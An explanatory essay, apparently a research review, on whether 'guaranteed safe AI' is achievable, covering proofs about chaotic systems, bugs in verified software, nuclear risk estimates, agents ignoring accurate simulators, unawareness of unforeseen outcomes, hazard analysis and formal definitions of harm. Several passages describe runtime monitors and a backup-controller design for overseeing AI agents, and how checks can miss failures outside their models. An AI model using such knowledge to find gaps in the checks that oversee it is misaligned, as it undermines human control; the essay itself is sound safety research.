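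If Carroll is right, the fundamental rules aren't missing, but Dickson can concede this and keep most of his case. The amount of computation limited the 2022 simulation to 20 minutes in one simple cell, and a better theory of gravity would not have extended it. In practice, biologists work with rules about proteins and tissues rather than deriving a cell's behaviour from particle physics, and those higher-level rules are incomplete. Hatfield-Dodds says that scientists still can't identify about 40% of the RNA in the human body, and that proving arbitrary DNA safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

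Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this when they say that even a perfect knowledge of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic. Dickson complains that they put this in a footnote and propose no solution. That is slightly unfair, because they do propose inferring the missing facts about human cells from observation and treating the remaining uncertainty cautiously. But they don't say where enough observations would come from, and for a new virus there may be none.

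Omohundro's other, better reply is that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. Chip makers already do something a little like this. They follow layout rules that keep a chip's electrical behaviour from disturbing its digital behaviour, so programmers can reason about ones and zeros without considering voltages.

The dispute about DNA synthesisers shows why design matters. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both take the proposal to be a machine that proves each sequence harmless to people. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that the proposals include a much narrower machine, one that provably can't make certain known pathogens. Comparing a sequence with a list doesn't require simulating a human body. A more cautious machine could refuse every sequence that a biosafety committee had not signed, and engineers could try to prove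 that nobody can bypass the signature check.

This looks achievable, but it also supports Hatfield-Dodds's point about moving the problem. The proof covers only the lock, so the committee still has to judge whether a sequence is dangerous. That division is sensible for many purposes, since committees already make such judgements for high-security laboratories. But the machine with the list will make a dangerous sequence that isn't on it, and the machine with the committee will make one if the committee doesn't know enough to reject it.

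Even systems built to be proved correct can fail because of something their designers left out of the model. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells so many times that the electrical disturbance changes bits stored nearby. In the digital model of the chip, reading one cell can't change another, so a proof based on that model doesn't cover the attack. Omohundro himself raises this example as a reason to model the electrical layer as well, and to have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never produce the dangerous pattern of reads. This is probably the right way to fix Rowhammer, but a sceptic would add that attackers found this gap before anyone had modelled it, and that the next gap may be in a layer nobody is thinking about.

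### Errors that double every two days

Measurement errors harm predictions much more in some systems than in others. In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers rounded to three decimal places instead of six. The new run matched the old one closely at first, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to initial conditions, and it is the defining feature of a chaotic system.

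If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, it grows about a thousandfold in 20 days (2^10 = 1,024). Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by about 20 days, and measuring them a million times more precisely extends it by about 40. Real weather is even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual storm clouds double within hours and then spread to larger features.

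The worry about initial conditions applies even when the physics is known. Lorenz's simulated weather followed equations that he had written himself. So Omohundro's point that people know the laws of everyday physics doesn't resolve this worry.

He answers it differently, arguing that a proof doesn't have to follow a system step by step. The total energy of a weight bouncing on an ideal spring stays constant, so a short proof can show how far the weight can ever move without predicting where it will be at any moment. Similar proofs are possible for some chaotic systems. In 1963, Lorenz published three simple equations that became a standard example of chaos. Mathematicians can't forecast their solutions far ahead, but they can prove that the solutions never leave a certain region. If everything in that region is safe, that proof is enough to show that the system stays safe.

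Ammann, ARIA's programme director, makes this her main reply to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need complete initial conditions. Dickson's claim that guarantees require highly detailed data about the starting state is therefore too strong, at least for a specification that only requires a quantity to stay within limits.

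It is hard to find limits narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the hospital reorders exactly what its patients used each week, and every order arrives, so its stock never changes. A program given only the information that weekly use and deliveries each lie between 80 and 120 doses will calculate that the stock could rise or fall by up to 40 doses in a week, and by up to 400 in ten weeks. These limits are too wide because the program doesn't account for deliveries always equalling use. Omohundro gives a simpler example, subtracting a number from itself, and says that better provers can keep track of such connections and find the true limits.

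Better proof methods can tighten the bounds on the hospital's stock. In a chaotic system, though, the true range of possible states also widens, and no method can correctly prove a bound narrower than that range. An uncertainty of one unit that doubles every two days becomes about a thousand units after 20 days, unless the system's natural limits stop it first. The proof that solutions to Lorenz's equations stay within a region doesn't establish which part of the region they will be in next month. A similar bound for weather might show that a town's temperature will stay between −40 and 50 degrees, which doesn't help a hospital predict a flu season.

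Ammann also applies the approach to Dickson's virus. She argues that we can show a virus can't infect people without simulating a body for years. It is enough to model whether any protein the virus codes for, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let the virus in. Each calculation needs to cover only a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells, and she accepts that drawback.

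The proposal greatly reduces the computation, and it is a real answer to the claim that only a full simulation will do. It is less clear whether the model is sound. HIV ordinarily has to attach to two different human proteins before it can enter a cell, so a check that tested whether any single pair was enough could miss it. Flagging every sequence that binds to any human surface protein would catch more, but as Ammann says, it would also catch many useful drugs. The check also covers only one kind of harm. It would miss a harmful sequence inserted directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson had already mentioned, and a virus that destroyed the wheat crop.

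Another way to limit the growth of errors is to predict only a short way ahead and then measure again. If errors double every two days and an operator takes measurements daily, an error grows by a factor of only about 1.4 between measurements. Ammann describes a design that uses this idea, the "black-box simplex architecture". An advanced controller runs the system for as long as a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety. A verifier checks whether the backup could still do so about two steps ahead, and switches control to the backup if it couldn't.

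This design needs a safe state to retreat to, and the danger must show up while there is still time to retreat. A drone over open ground suits the design because the backup can land it. The hospital meets neither condition, because its usual order carries its own risk and a bad decision in October may cause no visible problem until January.

The runtime checks that Ammann recommends would also switch the system to a cautious mode when observations stopped fitting the model. A commenter on Ammann's post found this revealing, and said that monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That doesn't follow, because the guarantee depends on the model, and monitoring looks for signs that the model has failed. But the commenter has a fair point about the word "guarantee", which many people would take to mean that no monitor was needed. The commenter also called it "risible"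 to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. That is too sweeping, since engineers have them for software and for some machines.

Ammann narrows the claim to much the same well-understood, non-chaotic areas that Dalrymple chose for his early applications. Her examples of good uses include electricity grids, which Dickson might accept. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and doesn't find it promising for chatbots. How much of the serious danger from AI lies in the well-understood areas remains in dispute, as does whether AI will help people extend the models to other areas in time.

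### Where verified software failed

People have tried proof most seriously in software, where researchers have looked for mistakes in programs that others had proved correct.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Each system lets several computers keep consistent copies of the same data even when messages arrive late or out of order, which is hard to program correctly. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

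Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered. Of the 16 bugs they found, 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. In a typical failure of such a layer, the proof assumes that the network never delivers a message twice, but the network does. The researchers then built a testing tool aimed at these boundaries, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

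Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found the same pattern in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can make a correct program behave incorrectly. The researchers generated random test programs, compiled each with several compilers, and looked for differences in the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

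One of the compilers tested was CompCert, which its developers had largely proved correct. The tests found mistranslations in early versions, but in a part the proof didn't cover. The developers then extended the proof, and by early 2011 about six years of computer time spent testing the version under development had turned up no mistranslations. CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs that were common in every other compiler tested.

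One of CompCert's remaining problems was in its model of the PowerPC processor. The model left out the limit on how large a number can fit into a certain instruction, because the developers expected the next program in the chain to reject any number that was too large. CompCert sometimes produced such numbers, and the next program did reject them, so nobody got a wrong translation. But the compiler had still produced code that was correct according to its model and that the real processor couldn't run.

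Supporters of proof can say that it did what they promised, because testers who tried hard to find mistakes in the verified parts found none, but found hundreds in comparable software. Critics can say that the failures were instead in the assumptions about networks, processors and users' needs, where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds would expect them.

How far this applies to a hospital depends on how much of the system lies outside the proof. For a compiler, that share is small, and Fonseca and colleagues could list the boundaries of each system and write tests for most of them. If a hospital proved its purchasing program correct, the unverified part would be its suppliers, patients, staff and the weather. The software results are good evidence that proof would remove errors from the program, but they give almost no support to the idea that it would correct wrong assumptions about the winter.

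### Where reactor risk models went wrong

Nuclear engineers have been calculating the chance of disasters that have hardly ever happened for longer than anyone else. Their method resembles a consequence-prediction pipeline. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, trace what happens if each safety system then works or fails, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a meltdown.

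The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, applied this method to two American power stations. It estimated about one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The group could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

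The explosion at Chernobyl followed in 1986, and in 2011 three cores melted at Fukushima. By then the world's power reactors had operated for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Five cores had melted in that time, or about one per 2,900 reactor-years, which is seven times the rate estimated in 1975. Counting Fukushima as a single accident gives three accidents, or about one per 4,800 reactor-years.

Many engineers consider this comparison unfair. The study covered American reactors of a particular type, while Chernobyl had a Soviet design with a known instability and no Western-style containment building. Three accidents are also a very small sample. We can test the objection by assuming the 1975 figure was right for every reactor and asking how surprising the record would then be.

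| What to count | Accidents observed | Chance of at least that many if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents worldwide | 3 in about 14,500 reactor-years | About 4% |
| The same, without Chernobyl and reactors of its type | 2 in about 14,000 | About 16% |
| The United States only | 1 in about 3,600 | About 16% |

In the first row the estimate looks too low, and in the others the accidents could easily be bad luck. Critics reply that people chose what to exclude after they knew where the accidents had happened. Critics can also make the record look worse by including partial meltdowns at early and experimental reactors. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer describes how experts defended risk assessment after that disaster. Some said the failure of one assessment had no bearing on others, some blamed people who had broken the rules, and some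 said engineers had since corrected the flaws. Each of these defenses may be true in a given case, but if experts can always use one of them, no accident can ever count against the method.

We can't tell from the record whether the figure of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was right. Being 95% confident that the rate is no higher would take about 60,000 reactor-years without a melt, four times the world's total by 2011. The same difficulty applies to Dalrymple and colleagues' error rate ε, and reactors are far better understood than most places where people would use AI agents.

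Multiplying the probabilities of independent failures gives very small numbers. If each of two backup generators fails on one occasion in 100, both fail together on one in 10,000. But if a flood also disables both on one occasion in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, which was designed for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, one of about 14 metres flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment at once. A model that left out the flood would have been wrong however accurately it described the generators. Risk analysts call uncertainty about such omissions "completeness uncertainty".

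Still, the 1975 study was useful apart from its headline number. Designers had worried mostly about the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, but the study found that small leaks, minor disturbances and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor disturbance, after which a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. A hospital's model might likewise correctly show that deliveries matter more than demand, even if nobody should believe its 1% estimate.

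### Agents given an accurate simulator

The critics' case suggests that a good enough model of the world would make agents safer or at least more capable. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents an almost perfect simulator.

Qian and colleagues tested nine models that can process images as well as text. The tasks were crossing a grid without falling into a hole, finding a place in a simulated building, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving puzzles by pushing boxes. At any point the agent could try a move in an exact copy of the environment, see the result, and then decide what to do in the original. The researchers compared these results with results on the same tasks without the copy. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

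| Model | Cases in which it used the simulator | Success without the simulator | Success with it available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | Nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
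| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could look ahead, and the model that looked ahead most often had the largest drop in performance. The GPT-5 models' gains of one or two points may be due to chance, although GPT-5 improved from 77% to 89% on the grid with the holes. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate each action before taking it, average performance fell further.

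The simulator's predictions were accurate, so the failures came from how the agents used them. Some agents planned repeatedly without acting. Others misread the simulation's results or lost track of the task. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though this may partly be because they called it more on hard problems. Agents also commonly simulated a single guess and treated a plausible result as confirmation. Qian and colleagues suggest that an agent should simulate several possibilities and compare them.

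They also gave the models a learned world model, the video generator Wan2.1, which produced imagined scenes to help them answer questions about pictures. It made almost no difference. Most models hardly used it, and GPT-5 never did. The models that used it often sent vague requests, got ambiguous scenes back and became more confused.

These results show that an accurate prediction may not lead to a better decision. This fits Wang and colleagues' survey *Towards Safe World Models*, in which prediction is only one of the stages that can fail. The results don't show that the world is hard to model, because the environments were small enough to copy exactly, which nobody can do with a hospital and its suppliers.

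A pipeline that can block actions avoids part of the problem, since it doesn't rely on the agent to ask for a prediction or to heed it, but something still has to interpret the prediction. Qian and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulators better. However, Zhao and colleagues saw GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model, ignore an optional predictor in household tasks.

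## Whether unforeseen outcomes can be covered

Suppose the hospital's agent places its large order and the usual manufacturer can't fill all of it. The supplier makes up the difference from a second manufacturer, whose vials hold the same drug at twice the concentration. A nurse draws up the usual volume, and the patient receives a double dose.

The hospital's model has variables for order size, the share delivered, demand and stock. By those measures the quarter went well, because the order arrived on time and nobody ran short. Updating on the delivery makes the model slightly worse, because it increases the weight from 0.9 to about 0.94 on the theory that the supplier is reliable, although the supplier was struggling.

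Better probabilities wouldn't help, because every probability in the model belongs to some combination of its variables, and no combination means "a patient received twice the intended dose". If the hospital had considered an overdose and ruled it out, the overdose would have a probability of zero, but here it has no probability at all. Economists call this unawareness, which means not having conceived of an outcome, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. Realizability doesn't protect against it either, since the true theory of deliveries could be on the hospital's list and still contain nothing about doses.

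### Why nobody can finish the list

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into a version of this problem in the 1970s when he tried to describe everyday actions in logic. To cross a river in a rowing boat, you need unbroken oars that fit the rowlocks and a boat that doesn't leak. Someone can always think of another condition to add. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

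His solution was a form of reasoning that assumes nothing prevents an action from working unless the known facts imply otherwise. People often reason this way, and it is sensible for planning a river crossing. But it is a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because it assumes that any obstacle nobody has mentioned does not exist.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced the same difficulty in his theory of rational choice. In his 1954 example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook considers two states of the world, "good" and "rotten", and ignores everything else. Savage called such a simplified description a "small world". He thought nobody could plan for the whole world in full detail, and admitted he had no general rule for choosing a good small world.

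A small world can include every possible case and still miss a harm. Every delivery to the hospital either arrives in full or doesn't, so those two states cover every case. But "arrives in full" includes both vials of the usual strength and vials of double strength, and the model treats both as harmless. Adding states helps only if someone knows which distinction to draw.

### What the 1998 theorem proves

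*Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) asks whether the usual models in economics can describe someone who is unaware of something. These models list the possible states of the world, and a person knows a fact if it is true in every state that the person considers possible. One of the paper's examples, which happened to the economist Oliver Hart, is a man who plans a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He doesn't know about the regulations and doesn't know that he lacks this knowledge.

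Their proof is short. Suppose a pharmacist is unaware of the concentration error, and call this fact *U*.

1. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a specific thing, since knowing it would make them aware of it. So in every state, the pharmacist doesn't know *U*.
2. In a standard model, people know whatever is true in every state. So the pharmacist knows that she doesn't know *U*.
3. Someone who is unaware of a thing is also unaware of being unaware of it. So the pharmacist is unaware of *U*.
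4. Someone who is unaware of a thing doesn't know that they don't know it. So the pharmacist doesn't know that she doesn't know *U*, which contradicts step 2.

If all these assumptions hold, nobody in the model can be unaware of anything.

Fritz and Lederman (2016) argue in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* that this doesn't justify the title of the 1998 paper. Some states are in a model only to describe what a person thinks, and there is no reason for the assumptions about awareness to hold in those states. When Fritz and Lederman require those assumptions only in states that represent real situations, they can build a three-state model in which someone is unaware of something.

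They also distinguish several meanings of "unaware", two of which matter here. The first is inattention, which a checklist can help with. The pharmacist knows that drugs come in different concentrations but isn't thinking about it, so a reminder would be enough. The second is lacking a concept, which a checklist can't supply if nobody has it. A doctor in 1890 couldn't have listed radiation burns as a danger of X-ray machines, because nobody had discovered X-rays.

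Other researchers have changed the models instead. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, introduced a more general kind of state space that allows unawareness, and *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness* (2024) proposes a new definition of knowledge that allows it within the standard state space. Unawareness can therefore be described mathematically, but an analyst who describes the pharmacist's unawareness of concentration errors must already have thought of them. Analysts can't use any of these models to discover what they have missed themselves, and that would be true even if the 1998 theorem were false.

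### Revising beliefs after a surprise

Once the hospital discovers the double-strength vials, it has to update its beliefs to include them. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it only moves probability among outcomes already in the model. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding an outcome. The rule reduces every old probability by the same proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between the old probabilities stay the same.

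Suppose the hospital gave "enough" a probability of 0.90 and "shortage" 0.10, and now adds "wrong dose" at 0.05. The old outcomes split the remaining 0.95 in the same nine-to-one ratio, so "enough" becomes 0.855 and "shortage" becomes 0.095.

The rule is reasonable if the discovery reveals nothing about the old outcomes. But *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) points out that becoming aware of something can be informative. The hospital has also learnt that its usual manufacturer couldn't fill the order, which makes a shortage more likely. And if wrong doses occur only in deliveries that the hospital would previously have counted as "enough", the whole 0.05 should come from that outcome's probability. The table compares the results. The last column shows the case where the discovery triples the odds of a shortage.

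| Outcome | Before | Old ratio kept | All taken from "enough" | Discovery triples the odds of a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.85 | 0.7125 |
| Shortage | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| Wrong dose | – | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Karni, with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), later generalised the rule so that a discovery can also rule out states that had seemed possible.

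Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries of new links between known actions and known outcomes. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but not the connection between them. A model with a variable for yellow fever would have covered the outcome but still classed the bowls as safe.

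The rule doesn't determine what probability to give the new outcome (0.05 here). It also applies only after the outcome is discovered, when a patient may already have been harmed.

### Estimating how much is missing

A more cautious hospital could reserve some probability in advance for "something else". It could estimate how much to reserve from past records, using a simple method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing.

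Suppose the hospital has recorded 500 incidents, and 30 of them are of kinds that occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 6% (30/500) of future incidents will be of kinds not yet in the record. To see why, imagine removing one incident at random. The chance that none of the other 499 is of the same kind is 30 in 500, because 30 of the incidents were the only ones of their kind.

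Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, discusses related rules for people who can't name what they are unaware of but can still judge how likely a novelty is. In one of them, the probability that the next incident is of a new kind is

(θ + α × number of kinds seen so far) / (θ + number of incidents so far)

where θ reflects how likely novelty seemed at the start and α how strongly past novelties suggest more to come. If the 500 incidents are of 60 kinds, setting θ = 1 and α = 0.5 gives 31/501, or about 6%. Setting α to zero gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838, and the answer falls to 1/501, or 0.2%. With the same record, the choice of α changes the estimate by a factor of 31.

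The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how finely the hospital sorts its incidents. If it uses only the categories "drug", "equipment" and "staff", it will soon have seen each one more than once, and the estimate will be zero. If it treats every difference in circumstances as a new kind, nearly every incident will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%. In either case, the estimate doesn't measure how severe new kinds of incident will be.

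Most importantly, all these methods assume that future incidents will arise much as past ones did. Schipper describes this as sampling "in a similar fashion" each time. New AI capabilities make that assumption doubtful. An agent that could only fill in order forms may gain the ability to negotiate with suppliers, and its old record contains no failed negotiations. Suppose a fifth of next year's incidents involve the new ability and half of those are of new kinds, a proportion nobody could estimate from the old record. The share of new kinds among all incidents would then rise from 6% to about 15% (0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%).

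The records are also uneven. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) studied the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 incidents. She warns that it contains too many attention-grabbing cases because it relies on journalists. It also misses harms that aren't separate events, such as the gradual effect of AI companions on human relationships. A Good–Turing estimate from this database would therefore be a better guide to how often news reports will describe new kinds of harm than to how often new kinds of harm will occur.

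Even an accurate 6% would be hard to use in a pipeline. It is a share of incidents, so the hospital would still need to know how often incidents happen and which orders make them more likely. If the hospital added a 2% chance of "something else" to every order and blocked anything above 2%, it would block almost every order, but if it ignored the 2%, the estimate would make no difference.

### Covering outcomes without listing them

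The best reply is that the hospital doesn't need a complete list of outcomes. A sound over-approximation that allows for any size of delivery covers causes that nobody has named. A simple rule can do the same, such as refusing any product whose code differs from the one staff already use. That rule would have stopped the double-strength vials even if nobody had thought about concentration, although refusing them might have caused a shortage.

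This works when the cause is unforeseen, but less well when the harm is, because no range of deliveries includes an overdose and the hospital would need a reason to check product codes.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with the losses people want to avoid, such as injury to a patient, and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. Analysts then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information each controller gets back. For every control action on the diagram, such as placing an order in the hospital, they consider four ways it could be unsafe.

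| How the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't take it when it is needed | The agent orders nothing and the stock runs out |
| The controller takes it when it is dangerous | The agent orders a product that staff don't know how to dose |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The new product arrives before the new dosing instructions |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | The agent cancels a standing order while patients still need the drug |

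Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen. They pay particular attention to controllers with false beliefs, such as a nurse who thinks a vial has the usual strength.

The four ways cover every case only in the sense that every unsafe action fits into one of them. A controller either takes an action or doesn't, and if the action is harmful, something must be wrong with the action itself, its timing or its duration. An analyst can go through all four and still not realise that a second manufacturer's product would be dangerous.

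The diagram matters even more. If it includes the nurse who measures the dose, the analysts will ask what could give the nurse a false belief about a vial, and they will probably think of its concentration. None of the questions will prompt them to consider this if the diagram leaves out everything past the stockroom. STPA is therefore complete at most relative to the diagram and the list of losses. It still has an advantage over a list of outcomes, because the diagram is short enough that a nurse can look at it and point out that the wards are missing.

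### How well people and AI systems find hazards

Leveson has described a comparison by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, in which experts applied several methods to one system from a nuclear plant. The experts didn't know that an accident had already happened with that design, and only the STPA analysis found the scenario that led to it. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single accident, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

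Two teams using the same method can produce very different results. In a 2009 study, Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two groups from one British hospital trust to work out, step by step, how the use of two antibiotics could go wrong. Only 17% of the failures the groups identified appeared on both lists.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose each team finds 60 hazards, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found a third of the first team's hazards. If it also found a third of all hazards, there are 180 in total. The teams have found 100 between them, so they missed 80. The real number missed is probably higher, because hazards that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other as well.

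Language models can produce much longer lists. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people on four uses of AI: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with service providers. GPT-4.1 mini simulated six participants, with attitudes ranging from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic", who listed the immediate consequences of each use, then the consequences of those, and then the effects on society. It did this 30 times for each use. 42 experts and 42 laypeople did a similar exercise, some of them with AI help.

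Other experts, who didn't know where the risks came from, judged 103 of 110 agent-generated risks to be systemic, or able to spread widely through society. For most groups of people working without AI, the share was between 12% and 43%. People working with AI listed about as many risks as the agents, but fewer of them were systemic. These results don't show that the agents were better at predicting harm, because nobody knows which of the risks will materialise, and the experts' own ideas, though less systemic, were rated more likely.

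The number of different consequences levelled off after about 20 runs, but the agents had still missed some. When seven specialists reviewed 85 of the risks, covering every use except the chatbot, they added 19 more. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the school and police would never hear of it. Another was electronic waste; the agents had listed no environmental risks. Levelling off shows only that the same agents have little to add, and a Good–Turing estimate based on their answers could show no more than that.

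A larger model didn't remove this gap. In a preliminary comparison, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini, but almost no environmental effects appeared in the output of any model tested. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that language models mostly rearrange risks people have already anticipated. If a pipeline used a language model to generate its outcome space, the list would probably be longer but still miss some of the same outcomes every time.

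Records of real harm can reveal what both people and models overlook. Hoffmann sorted incidents by six mechanisms and checked these categories against a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures, such as errors and biased outputs, contributed to 89 of the 200. The most relevant category here is what she calls integration harm, in which a system works as intended but harms people because of where it is used.

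Hoffmann's examples of integration harm include ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire and alerts the police. After Chicago introduced it, the alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and the police responded more slowly to emergency calls. A model of how accurately the system detects gunshots would have had no variable for those calls. Hoffmann says people often overlook integration harm because it is hard to anticipate, and she recommends consulting the people a system will affect before deploying it.

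The computer scientist Kristian Hammond argues that organisations shouldn't use the impossibility of a complete list of harms as a reason not to look for them. In *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, written for CASMI, the safety research centre he directs at Northwestern University, he suggests studying past incidents, changing the assumptions behind a product and tracing the effects, and asking its likely users to write scenarios of how it could help or harm them. He accepts that these techniques won't uncover everything. But the hospital could have learnt about double-strength vials by asking a nurse, since they are a familiar hazard to people who give injections.

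## Whether harm can be defined in a formal model

Suppose the hospital consults its nurses, adds a variable for the dose each patient receives, and ends up with a model that predicts every outcome correctly. The pipeline still has to identify which outcomes are harms. If a patient takes a drug and dies, the drug may have killed the patient, or it may have failed to stop a disease that would have been fatal anyway. The patient dies in both cases, but most people would say the drug harmed the patient only in the first.

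The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved concepts should replace it. Two groups have since tried to define harm with structural causal models: Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*.

### Comparing an outcome with what would have happened

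On the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. The modeller chooses a default action, such as giving no treatment, and a utility *U*, a number for how good each outcome is for the person. In its simplest form, the harm done by an action *a* that led to outcome *y* is

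harm(a, y) = Σ P(the default would have led to y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

The sum covers every outcome *y\** that the default might have produced. Taking the maximum with zero leaves out cases where the default would have been worse, which count as benefits. To predict harm in advance, the modeller averages over the outcomes the action might have. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient would die with it and recover without it.

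In this example, adapted from theirs, 50 of 100 patients would recover without treatment. Treatment A saves 30 of the other 50 and hurts nobody. Treatment B saves all 50 of them but kills 20 patients who would have lived.

| What happens to the patient | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50 | 30 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 30 | 50 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 20 |
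| Dies either way | 20 | 0 |
| Total recoveries with treatment | 80 | 80 |

The expected harm is zero for A and 20% for B, although 80 patients recover with each. (In the original example it is 10% for the second treatment, because half of the patients it kills would have died anyway.)

Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently favour the treatment that kills nobody. A patient who doesn't know which row they are in might reasonably be indifferent, since either treatment gives them an 80% chance of recovery. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a similar dispute in medicine. Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating if treatment raises the recovery rate, while Mueller and Pearl want to give extra weight to patients whom the treatment would kill. A pipeline that promises to limit the harm an agent causes has to side at least partly with Mueller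 and Pearl, because under the standard rule it would need only the recovery rates.

Richens and colleagues give harm this extra weight by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected utility. The agent then accepts harm only if the benefit is at least 1 + λ times as large. Treatment B benefits 50% of patients and harms 20%, so the agent prefers it to no treatment if λ is below 1.5.

### Why perfect trial results leave harm undetermined

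A trial of either treatment would show a recovery rate of 0.5 without it and 0.8 with it. Let *h* be the share of patients who recover only without treatment and *b* the share who recover only with it. Treating everyone gains *b* recoveries and loses *h*, so

b − h = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3

The share harmed can't be negative. Everyone in it dies with treatment, and only 20% of patients do, so it can't exceed 0.2 either. The trial therefore establishes only that

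0 ≤ h ≤ 0.2

Treatments A and B are the two extremes, and every value in between is also consistent with the trial. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely but would not narrow this range. No patient can both receive the treatment and go without it, so we can't tell from the trial which row of the table a patient belongs to.

Other information can narrow the range. Suppose 20 of the 100 patients carry a gene, and every carrier dies with treatment B but would recover without it, while everyone else recovers with it. A trial that reports carriers separately would show that *h* is exactly 0.2. Alternatively, pharmacologists might know that a drug either cures a patient or does nothing, in which case *h* is zero. If they are wrong, the model will miscalculate the harm even though it predicts both recovery rates perfectly.

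This also limits what an agent can learn from outcomes alone. Imagine two towns with identical recovery rates, where A is the harmless treatment in one and B in the other. An agent that scores only actions and their outcomes has no reason to choose differently in the two towns. If it always picks the same treatment, it picks the needlessly harmful one in one of them. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any such scoring rule there is some change in the environment after which an agent following the rule may choose an action that does more harm than another and is no better on average. Retraining in the new environment doesn't help. The theorem doesn't show how often such changes occur.

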